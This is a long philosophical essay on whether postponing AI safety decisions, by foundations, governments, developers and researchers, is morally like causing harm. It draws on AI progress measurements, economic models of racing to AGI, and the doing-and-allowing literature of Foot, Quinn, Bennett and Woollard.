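# Acts, omissions and the postponement of AI safety decisions

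## What is being postponed, who postpones it, and what happens meanwhile

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents, or systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Much of it depends on decisions such as whether to release a model, pass a law, pay for a campaign or change jobs. People often postpone these decisions until they know more. Philosophers have long disputed whether someone who lets a harm happen is responsible for it in the same way as someone who causes it. The dispute applies to these delays because AI development continues while people wait to decide.

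Suppose that in January an organisation asks a foundation to back a campaign for a pause, meaning a halt, by treaty or law, to the training of AI models more capable than today's. The foundation's staff are unsure, because a pause might avert a catastrophe but might also fail politically or let less careful companies take the lead. They commission a year-long study and promise an answer the following January. This may be prudent, but developers train stronger models during that year. By the time the study is finished, the campaign would have to halt a different generation of models from the one the staff set out to assess.

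### Terms

An omission is not doing something that one could have done. The foundation omits to fund the campaign, but a person with no money does not, because they could not have funded it. Doing harm means bringing it about, and allowing harm means failing to prevent harm that is already on its way. The difference does not depend on whether the person moves. A driver who rests a foot on the accelerator while the car runs towards a pedestrian does harm while hardly moving. Someone who sees a swimmer drowning and walks home allows the death, even though they are moving.

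Postponement means putting off a commitment to a later date, whether or not one studies the question meanwhile. A year spent researching the question and a year spent ignoring it are both postponements, and the campaign receives nothing during either, though the research may lead to a better decision afterwards. Postponing a decision about a pause delays only that decision, whereas a pause would delay AI development itself.

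The default trajectory is what will happen to AI development if a given decision-maker changes nothing. It includes whatever everyone else does, which could mean new laws, new models or a pause. It therefore depends on whose decision is being considered.

### Four decision-makers

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. If one of them puts off deciding whether its next model needs stronger safeguards and changes nothing else, its engineers keep training that model. The default during the delay is therefore the company's own conduct, which continues unless the company stops it.

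When a government postpones a law, as some legislatures have done even after passing one, companies continue to build AI under the existing rules. The government does not build the systems itself, but it could forbid companies from building them, which a foundation or a researcher could not. What happens during the delay is therefore partly something the government permits.

If a foundation does not fund a campaign, the money stays in the bank or goes to other grants, and the developers carry on much as they would if the foundation did not exist. How much this omission matters depends on whether another donor would fund the campaign instead and whether the campaign could have succeeded with the money.

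An individual researcher may be deciding whether to leave a developer for a safety group, or whether to spend a year on strategy research, the study of which goals and interventions to pursue. A researcher who postpones the decision stays in their present job by default. For an engineer at a frontier developer, that means another year of helping to build the models, but for a university researcher with no ties to a developer, it may make almost no difference to what gets built.

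So these people commit to quite different things when they say "let us wait a year." In each case, waiting does not by itself slow development.

### How fast the default moves

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the pace of AI progress. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure, called the "50% time horizon", with colleagues at METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

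METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works; agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another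 third.

 

In March 2025 the leading models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and METR has since raised its estimate of the pace of growth. The 2025 paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days overall and 130.8 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

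If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a wait of *w* months multiplies it by 2^(*w*/*d*). At the November rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a year's wait would multiply it by 2^(12/3.6), or about ten. A 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. This assumes that the trend holds for another year, and the result depends heavily on which estimate one uses.

| Doubling time | Source | Growth over a one-year wait |
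|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Ziegler and colleagues | 3.3 times |
| 196.5 days | METR, whole period | 3.6 times |
| 130.8 days | METR, from 2023 | 6.9 times |
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues | 10 times |

The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the times humans took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would leave the one-year multiple between about 8 and 13. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but if it shifts them all equally, the multiple doesn't change. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

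A task that is ten times longer is not necessarily ten times harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

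A more serious limit is the kind of task METR uses. Most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Models do worse when the work is messy. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons estimated from general capability scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, which is evidence against using the tenfold figure as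 a guide to ordinary research work.

The situation keeps changing while a decision is postponed. Epoch AI, a research group, tested four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: METR's time horizon, a general capability index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Only the last two provide support independent of METR's measure.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies on that estimate more than on any other source.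 It forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

### Why developers race

Some leaders of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions on building the technology. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) offer an economic explanation in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work.

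In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of winning the large reward for reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe ("doom") but delays AGI. Doom harms every firm, whichever one causes it. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and carries a higher risk of doom.

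When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose five equal firms are racing, and AGI brings doom with probability 0.6. If doom occurs, every firm loses 100. If AGI arrives safely, the winner gains 100 and the others gain nothing. The expected value of winning is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. But a firm that drops out while the others continue expects −60, because doom would still affect it. A firm that stays in has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it expects −60 + (0.4 × 100)/5 = −52. It does better by racing, unless its exit would cut the probability of doom by at least 8 percentage points.

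By the same reasoning, firms have a motive to want common rules. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that if a firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, possibly to everyone's benefit. A private intention to be careful would not have that effect, because rivals could not rely on it.

These results come from a model, and some change with its assumptions. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), adding players makes the competitors less reckless, and the danger comes from having at least two of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result by reasoning similar to the 2026 model's. Because failure harms every player, that harm cancels out of the choice between racing and holding back, which then depends on the fear that a rival will get there first. *Prizes,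 Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, denies that racing is in the racers' interest. Dung argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, by more than its proponents acknowledge, and that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. Dung also argues that international cooperation could limit a rival's chance of gaining such an advantage at much lower risk. If Dung is right, developers and states are making a mistake, and they might be persuaded to correct it. But persuading one firm of the danger may change little while the incentives stay as they are, if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, and a government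 that postpones a decision leaves those incentives in place.

### Four views of the wait

People who accept all of this can still disagree about the foundation's year of study. Some hold that postponing is a choice like any other, so the staff must defend a year of the default trajectory against the alternatives, as they would defend a grant. Others appeal to the doctrine of doing and allowing, under which doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. They conclude that a foundation that fails to prevent a danger is less to blame than a company that creates it. Defenders of waiting argue that the staff can learn from a year of study and that early rules may entrench mistakes, though late rules may allow harm. People who expect AI to cure diseases and relieve poverty regard delaying AI itself as the harmful omission.

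## The view that postponing is a choice like any other

People who think the foundation's staff must defend their year of study often say that "not deciding is deciding." The slogan can mean three claims of very different strength, and an argument that proves one may not support the others.

The weakest claim is that waiting has consequences. If the foundation waits a year, the campaign goes a year without the foundation's money, which may change the outcome. A stronger claim is that the staff choose to wait, so other people can fairly ask them why. "We haven't decided yet" would then describe their choice without justifying it. The strongest claim is that waiting carries the same moral weight as an act with the same result. If the delay led to a disaster that the campaign would have prevented, the staff would be as responsible as if they had caused it.

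Someone can accept that waiting has consequences and needs reasons, but deny that it has the same moral weight as an act. Most believers in the doctrine of doing and allowing take this position. They think that a passer-by who ignores a drowning child behaves very badly, but that pushing the child in would be even harder to justify.

### James's forced option

The American philosopher William James gave a classic argument that nobody can escape a choice by leaving it open. In his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*, he defended the right to hold a religious belief without proof. He called a choice between two hypotheses an "option", and he called an option forced when there is no third course. "Go out with your umbrella or without it" is not forced, because you can stay at home, but "Accept this truth or go without it" is, because a person who suspends judgment goes without it.

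James thought that religion presents a forced option, because if believers gain something by believing, agnostics miss it just as surely as atheists do. He compared the agnostic to a man who indefinitely puts off proposing to a woman because he isn't sure she will turn out to be an angel. The man loses her just as he would if he married someone else. James also observed that while people wait for proof, they live more or less as if religion were false, so suspending judgment has much the same practical effect as deciding against religion.

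Whether a decision about AI is forced in this sense depends on how one words it. *The Will to Believe*, a set of Princeton University course notes on the lecture, points out that "do X now or don't do X now" is always a forced option, since declining amounts to choosing not to do X. The foundation's option in January is forced because the foundation either pays for the campaign this year or doesn't. "Support a pause or oppose it" is not forced, because a foundation can do neither. "Fund the campaign some day or never" is not forced either, because waiting until next January leaves both answers open.

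Forced options are also very common, such as whether to buy a lamp today. James therefore called a forced option "genuine" only if both answers had some appeal and the choice was momentous. A choice is trivial rather than momentous if the opportunity will come again, little is at stake, or the decision can be reversed later. For example, a chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis and gets no clear result loses only the year.

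The foundation's staff are in the chemist's position only if the campaign will be worth about as much next January. They are not in that position if the legislature votes in March, or if a developer meanwhile publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up a trained system), since published weights cannot be recalled. The same test sometimes favours waiting. A company unsure whether to publish its own model's weights faces a forced option every day, but if it waits it can still publish later, whereas publishing cannot be undone.

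James's argument has limits when applied to AI. He let people follow their hopes only where evidence cannot settle the question, and evidence could settle some of what the staff want to know, such as whether voters would support a pause. He thought waiting was right for most scientific questions, because the facts stay the same and there is seldom any hurry. He noted that courts, however, have to decide on the best evidence they can get at the time. A foundation deciding on an application is in some ways more like a court than a scientist. It also has an easier task than James's believer, because it can fund a campaign it thinks will probably fail, if the possible gain is large enough.

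A more important difference is that James was writing about people who take risks for themselves. He claimed the right to choose "my own form of risk". Governments, foundations and developers choose risks for other people, who may not have agreed to either acting or waiting. James ended with a passage from the jurist James Fitzjames Stephen about travellers caught in a snowstorm on a mountain pass. They will freeze if they stand still, and they may fall to their deaths if they take the wrong path. The travellers need a reason to stand still, just as they need a reason to walk, but nothing in the story shows which is better. James said people may wait if they like, at their own peril. He gives good grounds for asking the foundation for its reasons, but he never discusses whether failing to prevent a harm is as bad as causing it.

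### "It would have happened without me"

People who wait can answer that the danger does not come from them, since developers would have trained the same models if the foundation had never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains why this excuse is tempting. If something bad happens in a world where you don't exist, you are not responsible for it. If you are added to that world and do nothing, the same bad thing happens, so it may seem that you have contributed nothing and are still not responsible.

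The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought this was a mistake, and that only confusion makes "I could have prevented it" sound like "I had nothing to do with it". In the world without the foundation, no staff turned down or put off the grant, so we can't learn anything about their behavior from the outcome. In the actual world they could have acted and did not, and the outcome is partly a result of what they chose to do with their money.

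The excuse that someone else would have done the same thing also fails for many people who act. The encyclopedia recounts Howard-Snyder's example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. Franz is still a killer, even though his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time if Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat. An engineer at a frontier developer who says "someone else would do my job" may be right that resigning would change little, but that does not show that the engineer has no part in what the company builds.

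Bennett's reply shows that someone who could have helped may have to explain why they didn't, but not that they are as much to blame as someone who caused the harm. Bennett did believe that doing harm is in itself no worse than allowing it, but he argued for that separately, based on his analysis of how the two differ.

His reply also depends on the words "could have prevented". A single grant would rarely be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a grant would raise the chance of a pause from 2% to 3%, and that a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. If a year's delay loses that extra chance for good, it raises the risk by 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. With millions of lives at stake, that is a great deal to give up, and the staff should have a good reason for it. But if the catastrophe came, it would be misleading to say that they could have prevented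 it, because they could only have made it slightly less likely.

### Governments

The most ambitious argument for equal weight concerns governments and comes from a debate about the death penalty. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) asked what would follow if each execution deterred about 18 murders, as one study had estimated. They did not vouch for the figure, and other researchers strongly disputed it. But they argued that if the figure were right, a government could not justify refusing to execute people by saying that execution is killing, while refusing merely fails to save the people whom others murder.

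Sunstein and Vermeule's main reason is that a government always has some policy in force. They imagine officials choosing between two packages of measures against murder, identical except that one includes the death penalty. Officials who keep the old package have chosen it as much as they would have chosen the new one. The law also settles what private people may do to one another. If a court refuses to stop a factory from polluting a neighbour's air, it has in effect given the factory a right to pollute. Sunstein and Vermeule also imagine a queen who writes all the laws on homicide and then, when her subjects kill each other, claims a private person's freedom not to get involved. Nobody would accept this, because her laws helped to determine how often they kill.

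Sunstein and Vermeule also examine why we might judge individuals less harshly for omissions than for acts. People who injure others usually show a worse character than people who fail to help. A general duty to help would leave people little freedom to live their own lives, and working out the effects of everyone's omissions would be overwhelming. They argue that these reasons lose their force for officials, who cannot say that a request to protect the public violates their liberty.

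The argument also applies to AI. A legislature that postpones an AI bill leaves in force the laws under which companies rent data centres, keep their methods secret and release models. These laws are a policy on AI, even if no one wrote them with AI in mind, and the public can ask why the legislature would rather keep them for another year than pass the bill. This doesn't mean the bill should pass. Sunstein and Vermeule say that rejecting the distinction between acts and omissions is only the start of the analysis, and that officials must still compare the effects of each policy.

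The main reply to this view is that it attacks the distinction between acting and not acting, when the one that matters is between doing harm and allowing it. Hosein, in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, agrees that governments are always acting but denies that they are always doing harm. A driver who has swerved onto the pavement must turn the wheel to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but if he does nothing and runs the pedestrian over, he has still killed someone. Similarly, a state has to pay for courts and inspectors to avoid imprisoning innocent people, and for police to prevent crime. Both require action, but a state that imprisons an innocent person harms that person, whereas a state that doesn't prevent a crime fails to protect the victim.

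Hosein adds that a death can depend on a policy without the government having killed anyone. Suppose I trip a stranger at an airport, she misses her flight, and someone murders her in the lounge. She would have lived if I hadn't tripped her, but the murderer is responsible for her death because the murderer chose to kill her. By the same reasoning, a government does not authorise something merely by failing to forbid it. Hosein also does not think that the state's duty to protect its citizens makes failing to protect them as bad as harming them. A bodyguard has a special duty to stop others from punching the client, but also a special duty not to punch the client. The role strengthens both duties, so harming remains worse than failing to protect.

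Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* (2011), also thinks that Sunstein and Vermeule chose the wrong target, and warns that their argument proves too much. After Congress repealed federal speed limits in 1995, one study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. Lee says that on Sunstein and Vermeule's view, the federal government seems to have killed those people. But Lee also argues that because governments owe their citizens protection, the difference between causing and allowing harm is not enough to free them of responsibility for deaths that follow from their policies.

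These replies are less useful to a government that postpones an AI law than to one that refuses to execute people. Steiker, in *No, capital punishment is not morally required* (2005), accepts that governments are a distinctive kind of moral agent in civil regulation, and objects only when Sunstein and Vermeule extend the point to punishment. A law on AI safety would usually be civil regulation. Hosein's distinction mainly protects people's lives and bodies, whereas a rule requiring a company to test its models takes up the company's time and money. A government that postpones such a rule can't say that it is refusing to kill some people to save others, unless the rule would itself cause deaths by holding back useful AI.

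Governments therefore have to justify postponing decisions on AI safety, even if Hosein is right that allowing harm is not as bad as doing it. They might still say that they foresee the harm but don't intend it. Enoch argues in *Intending, foreseeing, and the state* (2007) that this distinction has no moral weight of its own when a state acts.

### When people wait by doing research

People in AI safety who postpone a decision are often doing research, and some of their colleagues have begun to ask whether that is a good enough reason to wait. Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, looks at the dangers that would remain if AI systems reliably did what their makers wanted. These include misuse, mass unemployment, the mistreatment of AI systems that may have feelings, and serious moral mistakes about how to use the technology.

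Dickens argues that if transformative AI arrives within ten years, research will not solve these problems in time. Nobody can tell how much work they need, and philosophers have made little progress on similar questions in 300 years. Failing to solve even one of the several problems could be catastrophic, and most research addresses only one of them. If there were six, each with an independent 50% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all six would be 1/2⁶, or less than 2%. Progress on one problem might help with others, which would improve the odds, but the AI Futures Project's forecasts leave much less than ten years.

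Dickens considers four other approaches:

- studying which approach to take
- pausing frontier development
- building human-level AI and using it to solve the problems before anyone builds something more powerful
- finding out how to make a superintelligent system solve them

Dickens says the first soon stops being useful because at some point people have to pick a strategy. Dickens doubts that a pause is achievable or would even help, but prefers it because the alternatives look worse. Dickens asks researchers to argue for research rather than take it for granted, but does not accuse them of doing harm.

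One commenter, calebp, questions whether the problems will stay unsolved, arguing that if people could solve them, human-level AI should be able to as well, and that more powerful systems would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people are now. The essay's first answer is that AI will probably become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so much more powerful systems may arrive before the philosophical work is done. Its second is that people don't always act on solutions. Dickens writes that moral philosophers almost all agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. If calebp is right, some problems can wait for better AI, provided that it is safe and that people use it for this purpose. That would be the kind of justification for waiting that Dickens asks for.

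The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, changed its own strategy for similar reasons. It had long concentrated on technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the right goals. MIRI (2024) announced a turn towards policy and public communication. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it had new hope for policy because the release of ChatGPT and other developments had led policymakers to take the risk more seriously. It now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the aim more bluntly, as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

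MIRI continued to do research, and its change of course took time. At the end of 2024 a member of its communications team, answering a question from a forum user, Roko, said that it still did some alignment work, "though much less than before". Changing course was a large part of why MIRI had seemed quiet that year. An organisation that decides to act may therefore spend months getting ready.

A commenter on MIRI's announcement predicted that it would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research. If postponing is a choice like any other, MIRI is responsible for the research it doesn't do while it campaigns, as well as for the campaigning it didn't do while it was doing research. Its case for campaigning therefore depends on a judgment about which of the two is more likely to work.

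### People who see nothing they can do

Another of Dickens's commenters, Tax Geek, wants a global pause but has "no idea" how to help bring one about. Tax Geek researches inequality and the concentration of power instead, having at least some idea how to work against them. Many researchers are probably in the same position. People can omit only what they could have done, so it seems wrong to say that Tax Geek is omitting to pause AI.

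No single researcher can pause AI, so none of them omits to pause it. But some could take smaller steps, such as giving money, speaking to a legislator or joining a campaign. James described a train full of passengers who let a few robbers take everything. Each passenger is brave enough to resist but expects the robbers to shoot anyone who stands up alone. The passengers could stop the robbery if they all trusted one another to rise. No passenger can stop it alone, so none omits to do that, but each may omit to find out whether the others would join in.

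Not knowing what one can do is also different from being unable to do anything. A researcher who has never looked for a useful step has a weaker excuse than one who has searched and found none. This is one defence of strategy research, and the defence is strongest if the search has an end date.

The excuse is weaker still for more powerful decision-makers. A government can pass a law, though it may not be able to stop development abroad, and a developer can stop training its own models, though its rivals may carry on. Each can fairly say that it could not have ended the danger alone, but it still had a decision to make.

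### Does everyone answer for everything?

If every omission counted as much as an act, nobody could meet the demands of morality. While the foundation's staff study a pause, they are also not paying for measles vaccines, and almost nobody else is either. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if allowing harm were as bad as doing it, there should be an outcry at our failure to prevent the deaths of millions of children in poor countries. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, while others take it as evidence that the view is mistaken.

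Defenders of the view can limit it according to people's roles. If your houseplants die while you are away, the neighbour who promised to water them owes you an explanation, even though anyone with a key could have done it. Sunstein and Vermeule note that an omission can count as an action when someone has a duty to act, especially if that person helped to create the danger. A frontier developer fits that description closely, and a safety regulator has a duty because of its office, but a university historian has neither a duty to act nor a part in creating the danger. A foundation set up to reduce risks from AI also has more to explain than one set up to support the arts.

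The more easily someone could help, the harder it is to excuse their not helping. A donor who could easily pay for the whole campaign needs a better reason for not helping than one who could pay for a day of it, and someone who would have to give up a career to help has a better excuse than either.

Other people's reasonable expectations also matter. The philosopher Randolph Clarke argues in *Omissions* (2014) that not doing something usually counts as an omission only if some norm, standard or ideal calls for doing it. The foundation has created an expectation by promising an answer next January. The campaign may put off hiring, and other donors may hold back until they hear the result. An immediate refusal would have left them free to make other plans.

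But expectations are an uncertain guide to a new danger. People know what to expect of a lifeguard because drowning is a familiar risk. There is no comparable custom about who should prevent an AI catastrophe, and if responsibility depended on custom alone, everyone might be blameless. Responsibility must therefore also depend partly on ability. Someone who sees a grave danger and can easily reduce it has a reason to act, even if nobody expects them to.

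These replies make the view easier to believe, but they also weaken it. The duty not to poison a stranger binds everyone, regardless of their job or what others expect of them. If the duty to prevent a poisoning depends on role, ability and expectation, then letting one happen does not always weigh as much as committing one. The claim of equal weight is most plausible for governments, whose role is to protect everyone under their laws, but even there its defenders must answer Hosein's objection.

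## The view that allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it

Hosein's objection rests on the doctrine of doing and allowing, which many people apply without having a name for it. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the debate, the philosopher Fiona Woollard imagines a mountain rescue worker driving two badly injured men to hospital. The worker passes a third man, Charlie, who is stuck in the path of a rolling boulder. If the worker stops to free Charlie, the two injured men will die. Most people think the worker may drive on. But suppose instead the boulder blocks the road, and the worker can get past only by pushing it down the slope onto Charlie. Most people think that would be wrong, even though Charlie dies and the other two live in both cases.

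The doctrine accounts for both reactions because it implies that saving two lives justifies letting Charlie die but not killing him.

Parents who let their child starve still have no justification, while someone who kills an attacker in self-defence may have an excellent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns against confusing the distinction between doing and allowing harm with several others. The distinction doesn't depend on intention, because a driver can kill a pedestrian by accident and an heir can let a child drown on purpose. It doesn't depend on difficulty either. Preventing harm can be as easy as throwing someone a lifebelt, while a driver whose brakes have failed may have to cling to a tree to keep the vehicle from rolling into someone. Certainty is also a separate matter. A poisoner whose dose had a 20% chance of failing has still killed the victim, while the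 only person able to water a plant allows its death by not watering it, even though that death is certain.

People who reject the doctrine can avoid the endless demands described earlier only by making morality far more permissive. Woollard points out in a companion survey, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, that we would then be free to kill strangers to pursue our own projects, just as we now let them die.

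### Four ways to draw the line

Defenders of the doctrine have to explain how doing harm differs from allowing it and why the difference matters morally, which has turned out to be surprisingly hard.

Philippa Foot, who began the modern debate in 1967, treated a death as the result of a sequence of events, like the one a coroner traces. An agent can initiate the sequence by pushing a boulder, sustain it by keeping the boulder rolling when it would have stopped, enable it by removing a barrier, or forbear to prevent it by leaving the boulder to roll. Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing as allowing it, though other philosophers dispute her treatment of removed barriers. She also thought that an actor who stays at home on the night of the play spoils the performance rather than merely letting it go badly.

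Warren Quinn tested Foot's account with a man who usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The man has allowed the death, but it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before he left, so it is unclear what sequence he allowed to continue. Woollard replies in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that timing is irrelevant, and that the sequence only has to be independent of the man's behaviour. But whether someone does harm or allows it, the harm usually depends on their behaviour in one sense, because it would not have happened if they had behaved differently. Woollard concedes that Foot's account is incomplete without an explanation of what other kind of independence is involved.

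On Quinn's own account, an agent does harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm when that contribution is a failure to act. The rescue worker who drives past Charlie allows his death, because the driving is relevant only as the reason the worker did not free him.

Quinn made one exception. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to rescue some people from drowning, and you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run so that you can reach the people in the water. Quinn thought that you kill the person on the track, even though you have not moved, because the train's movement serves your purpose. If you had left the train running for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would only have let the person die. The train does the same thing in both versions, so Quinn's distinction depends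 partly on what the passenger wants, which is awkward because it is supposed to be separate from intention. Jonathan Bennett made the more basic objection that Quinn never explained what an action is, which leaves it unclear why failing to help is not an action, or why pushing the boulder is not a failure to leave it alone.

Bennett proposed distinguishing doing harm from allowing it by counting the ways the agent could have behaved at the time. If most of them would have avoided the harm, the agent did it, and if most would have led to it, the agent allowed it. For example, someone who pours salt on a slug has killed it, because most of the things they could have done did not involve pouring salt on it. Someone who doesn't move a slug before a car runs it over has let it die, because most of the things they could have done did not involve moving it out of the way.

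Quinn replied with two cases in which Henry is in a room with a device that can set off an explosion and kill Bill. In the dust case, dust will settle and close an electric circuit, triggering the explosion, unless Henry moves. In the motion-detector case, any movement by Henry sets off the explosion. By Bennett's count, Henry kills Bill if he sits still in the dust case, because almost any movement would have saved Bill, but merely lets Bill die if he waves an arm in the motion-detector case, because almost any other movement would also have set off the explosion. Both verdicts seem backwards. It also seems that Henry may sit still in the dust case if he must do so to save five other people, but may not wave his arm to save five in the motion-detector case.

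Bennett thought that we misjudge cases of stillness because staying still is so seldom the only way to bring about a result we care about. He described someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and will suffocate her if he does not move. Staying still does look like killing in that case, so it is not always merely allowing harm. But the example does not make it more natural to say that Henry kills Bill in the dust case. Bennett's test also gives odd results when a second killer is waiting in case the first one hesitates.

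Bennett concluded that his distinction has no moral importance, since it is hard to see why the number of ways to avoid a harm should matter in itself. He thought the difficulty of avoiding the harm matters instead. Killing is usually easy to avoid and letting die is often not, which would explain why we generally think killing is worse. When the two are equally hard to avoid, and everything else is equal, he saw no moral difference.

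Woollard thinks Bennett dismissed his own distinction too quickly. A duty not to push people into rivers leaves you free to do almost anything else, while a duty to pull them out requires you to make quite specific movements and use your body for their benefit. In *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, she also argues that the distinction can matter even if Bennett analysed it correctly. People cannot consider every harmful consequence of their behaviour, so morality can require them to attend only to those that something makes easy to notice.

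Woollard's own account returns to Foot's sequences. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard 2013) describes Bob, who must get to hospital at once because a poisonous snake has bitten him. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards a trapped man, Victor, and Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but he goes on to the hospital. In the other, the boulder blocks the road and Bob pushes it towards Victor. To explain how Victor died in the second version, we say that Bob pushed the boulder and it rolled down the hill and hit Victor. The absence of a wall in the boulder's path is also relevant, but only as a background condition.

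Woollard distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by whether a fact about the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence leading to the harm or part of the background. Positive facts, such as the boulder's rolling, are suited to be links in a sequence. Negative facts, such as the absence of a wall, are normally background, though she makes an exception for some barriers that belong to the victim. If Bob pushes the boulder, he does harm, because his push is a link in the sequence. If the boulder is already rolling and he does not put his car in the way, he allows harm, because the fact that he did not block it is like the absence of a wall.

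This lets her connect the distinction with what she calls imposition. When Bob pushes the boulder, a chain of positive facts connects his behaviour to Victor's body, and Bob imposes on Victor. If morality required Bob to use his car as a barrier, Victor's needs would impose on Bob, because Bob would have to put his car, and in this case his life, at Victor's disposal.

### Whose body is it?

Quinn's defence of the doctrine begins with a conflict between the right not to be killed and the right to be saved. If the right to be saved were stronger, we would be allowed to kill two people to save one. But as soon as we threaten the two, they also need saving, and their combined rights to be saved outweigh the right of the one. Quinn thought this incoherent and concluded that the right to be saved cannot be stronger.

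That leaves the possibility that the two rights are equally strong. In that case, whether others may destroy my body would depend only on whether they would gain more than I would lose. My wishes would have no special authority. Quinn concluded that my body would "belong to the human community" rather than to me, and that the community could use it wherever it did the most good.

Frances Howard-Snyder pointed out that Quinn showed that people need some special protection, but not why it should be protection against harm that others do rather than harm they allow. His argument does not rule out arbitrary alternatives, such as giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body or to the rights of children.

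Woollard uses the idea of imposition to defend the doctrine that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. She argues that if something is mine, my needs and wishes must count for more than other people's in deciding what happens to it. A car isn't mine if anyone may drive it whenever they need it more than I do. Likewise, my body isn't mine if other people may damage it, or require me to use it for them, whenever that would do more good. I therefore need a rule against their doing harm to me and permission to let some harms happen to them, and the doctrine provides both.

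A critic might ask why ownership of one's body should protect a person from a push but not from the river, since someone who drowns loses control of their body just as completely as someone who is shot. Woollard's answer has to be that the river is not another person intruding, whereas a rescuer under a duty to help would be giving up something of their own. This is persuasive when the rescuer would lose a leg. It is less persuasive when they would only get their shoes wet, but she does not need it to be, because she accepts that other considerations can override a person's authority over what is theirs. The argument does not settle how strong those considerations must be, so someone could accept all of it and still not know whether Bob may push the boulder to save a hundred people.

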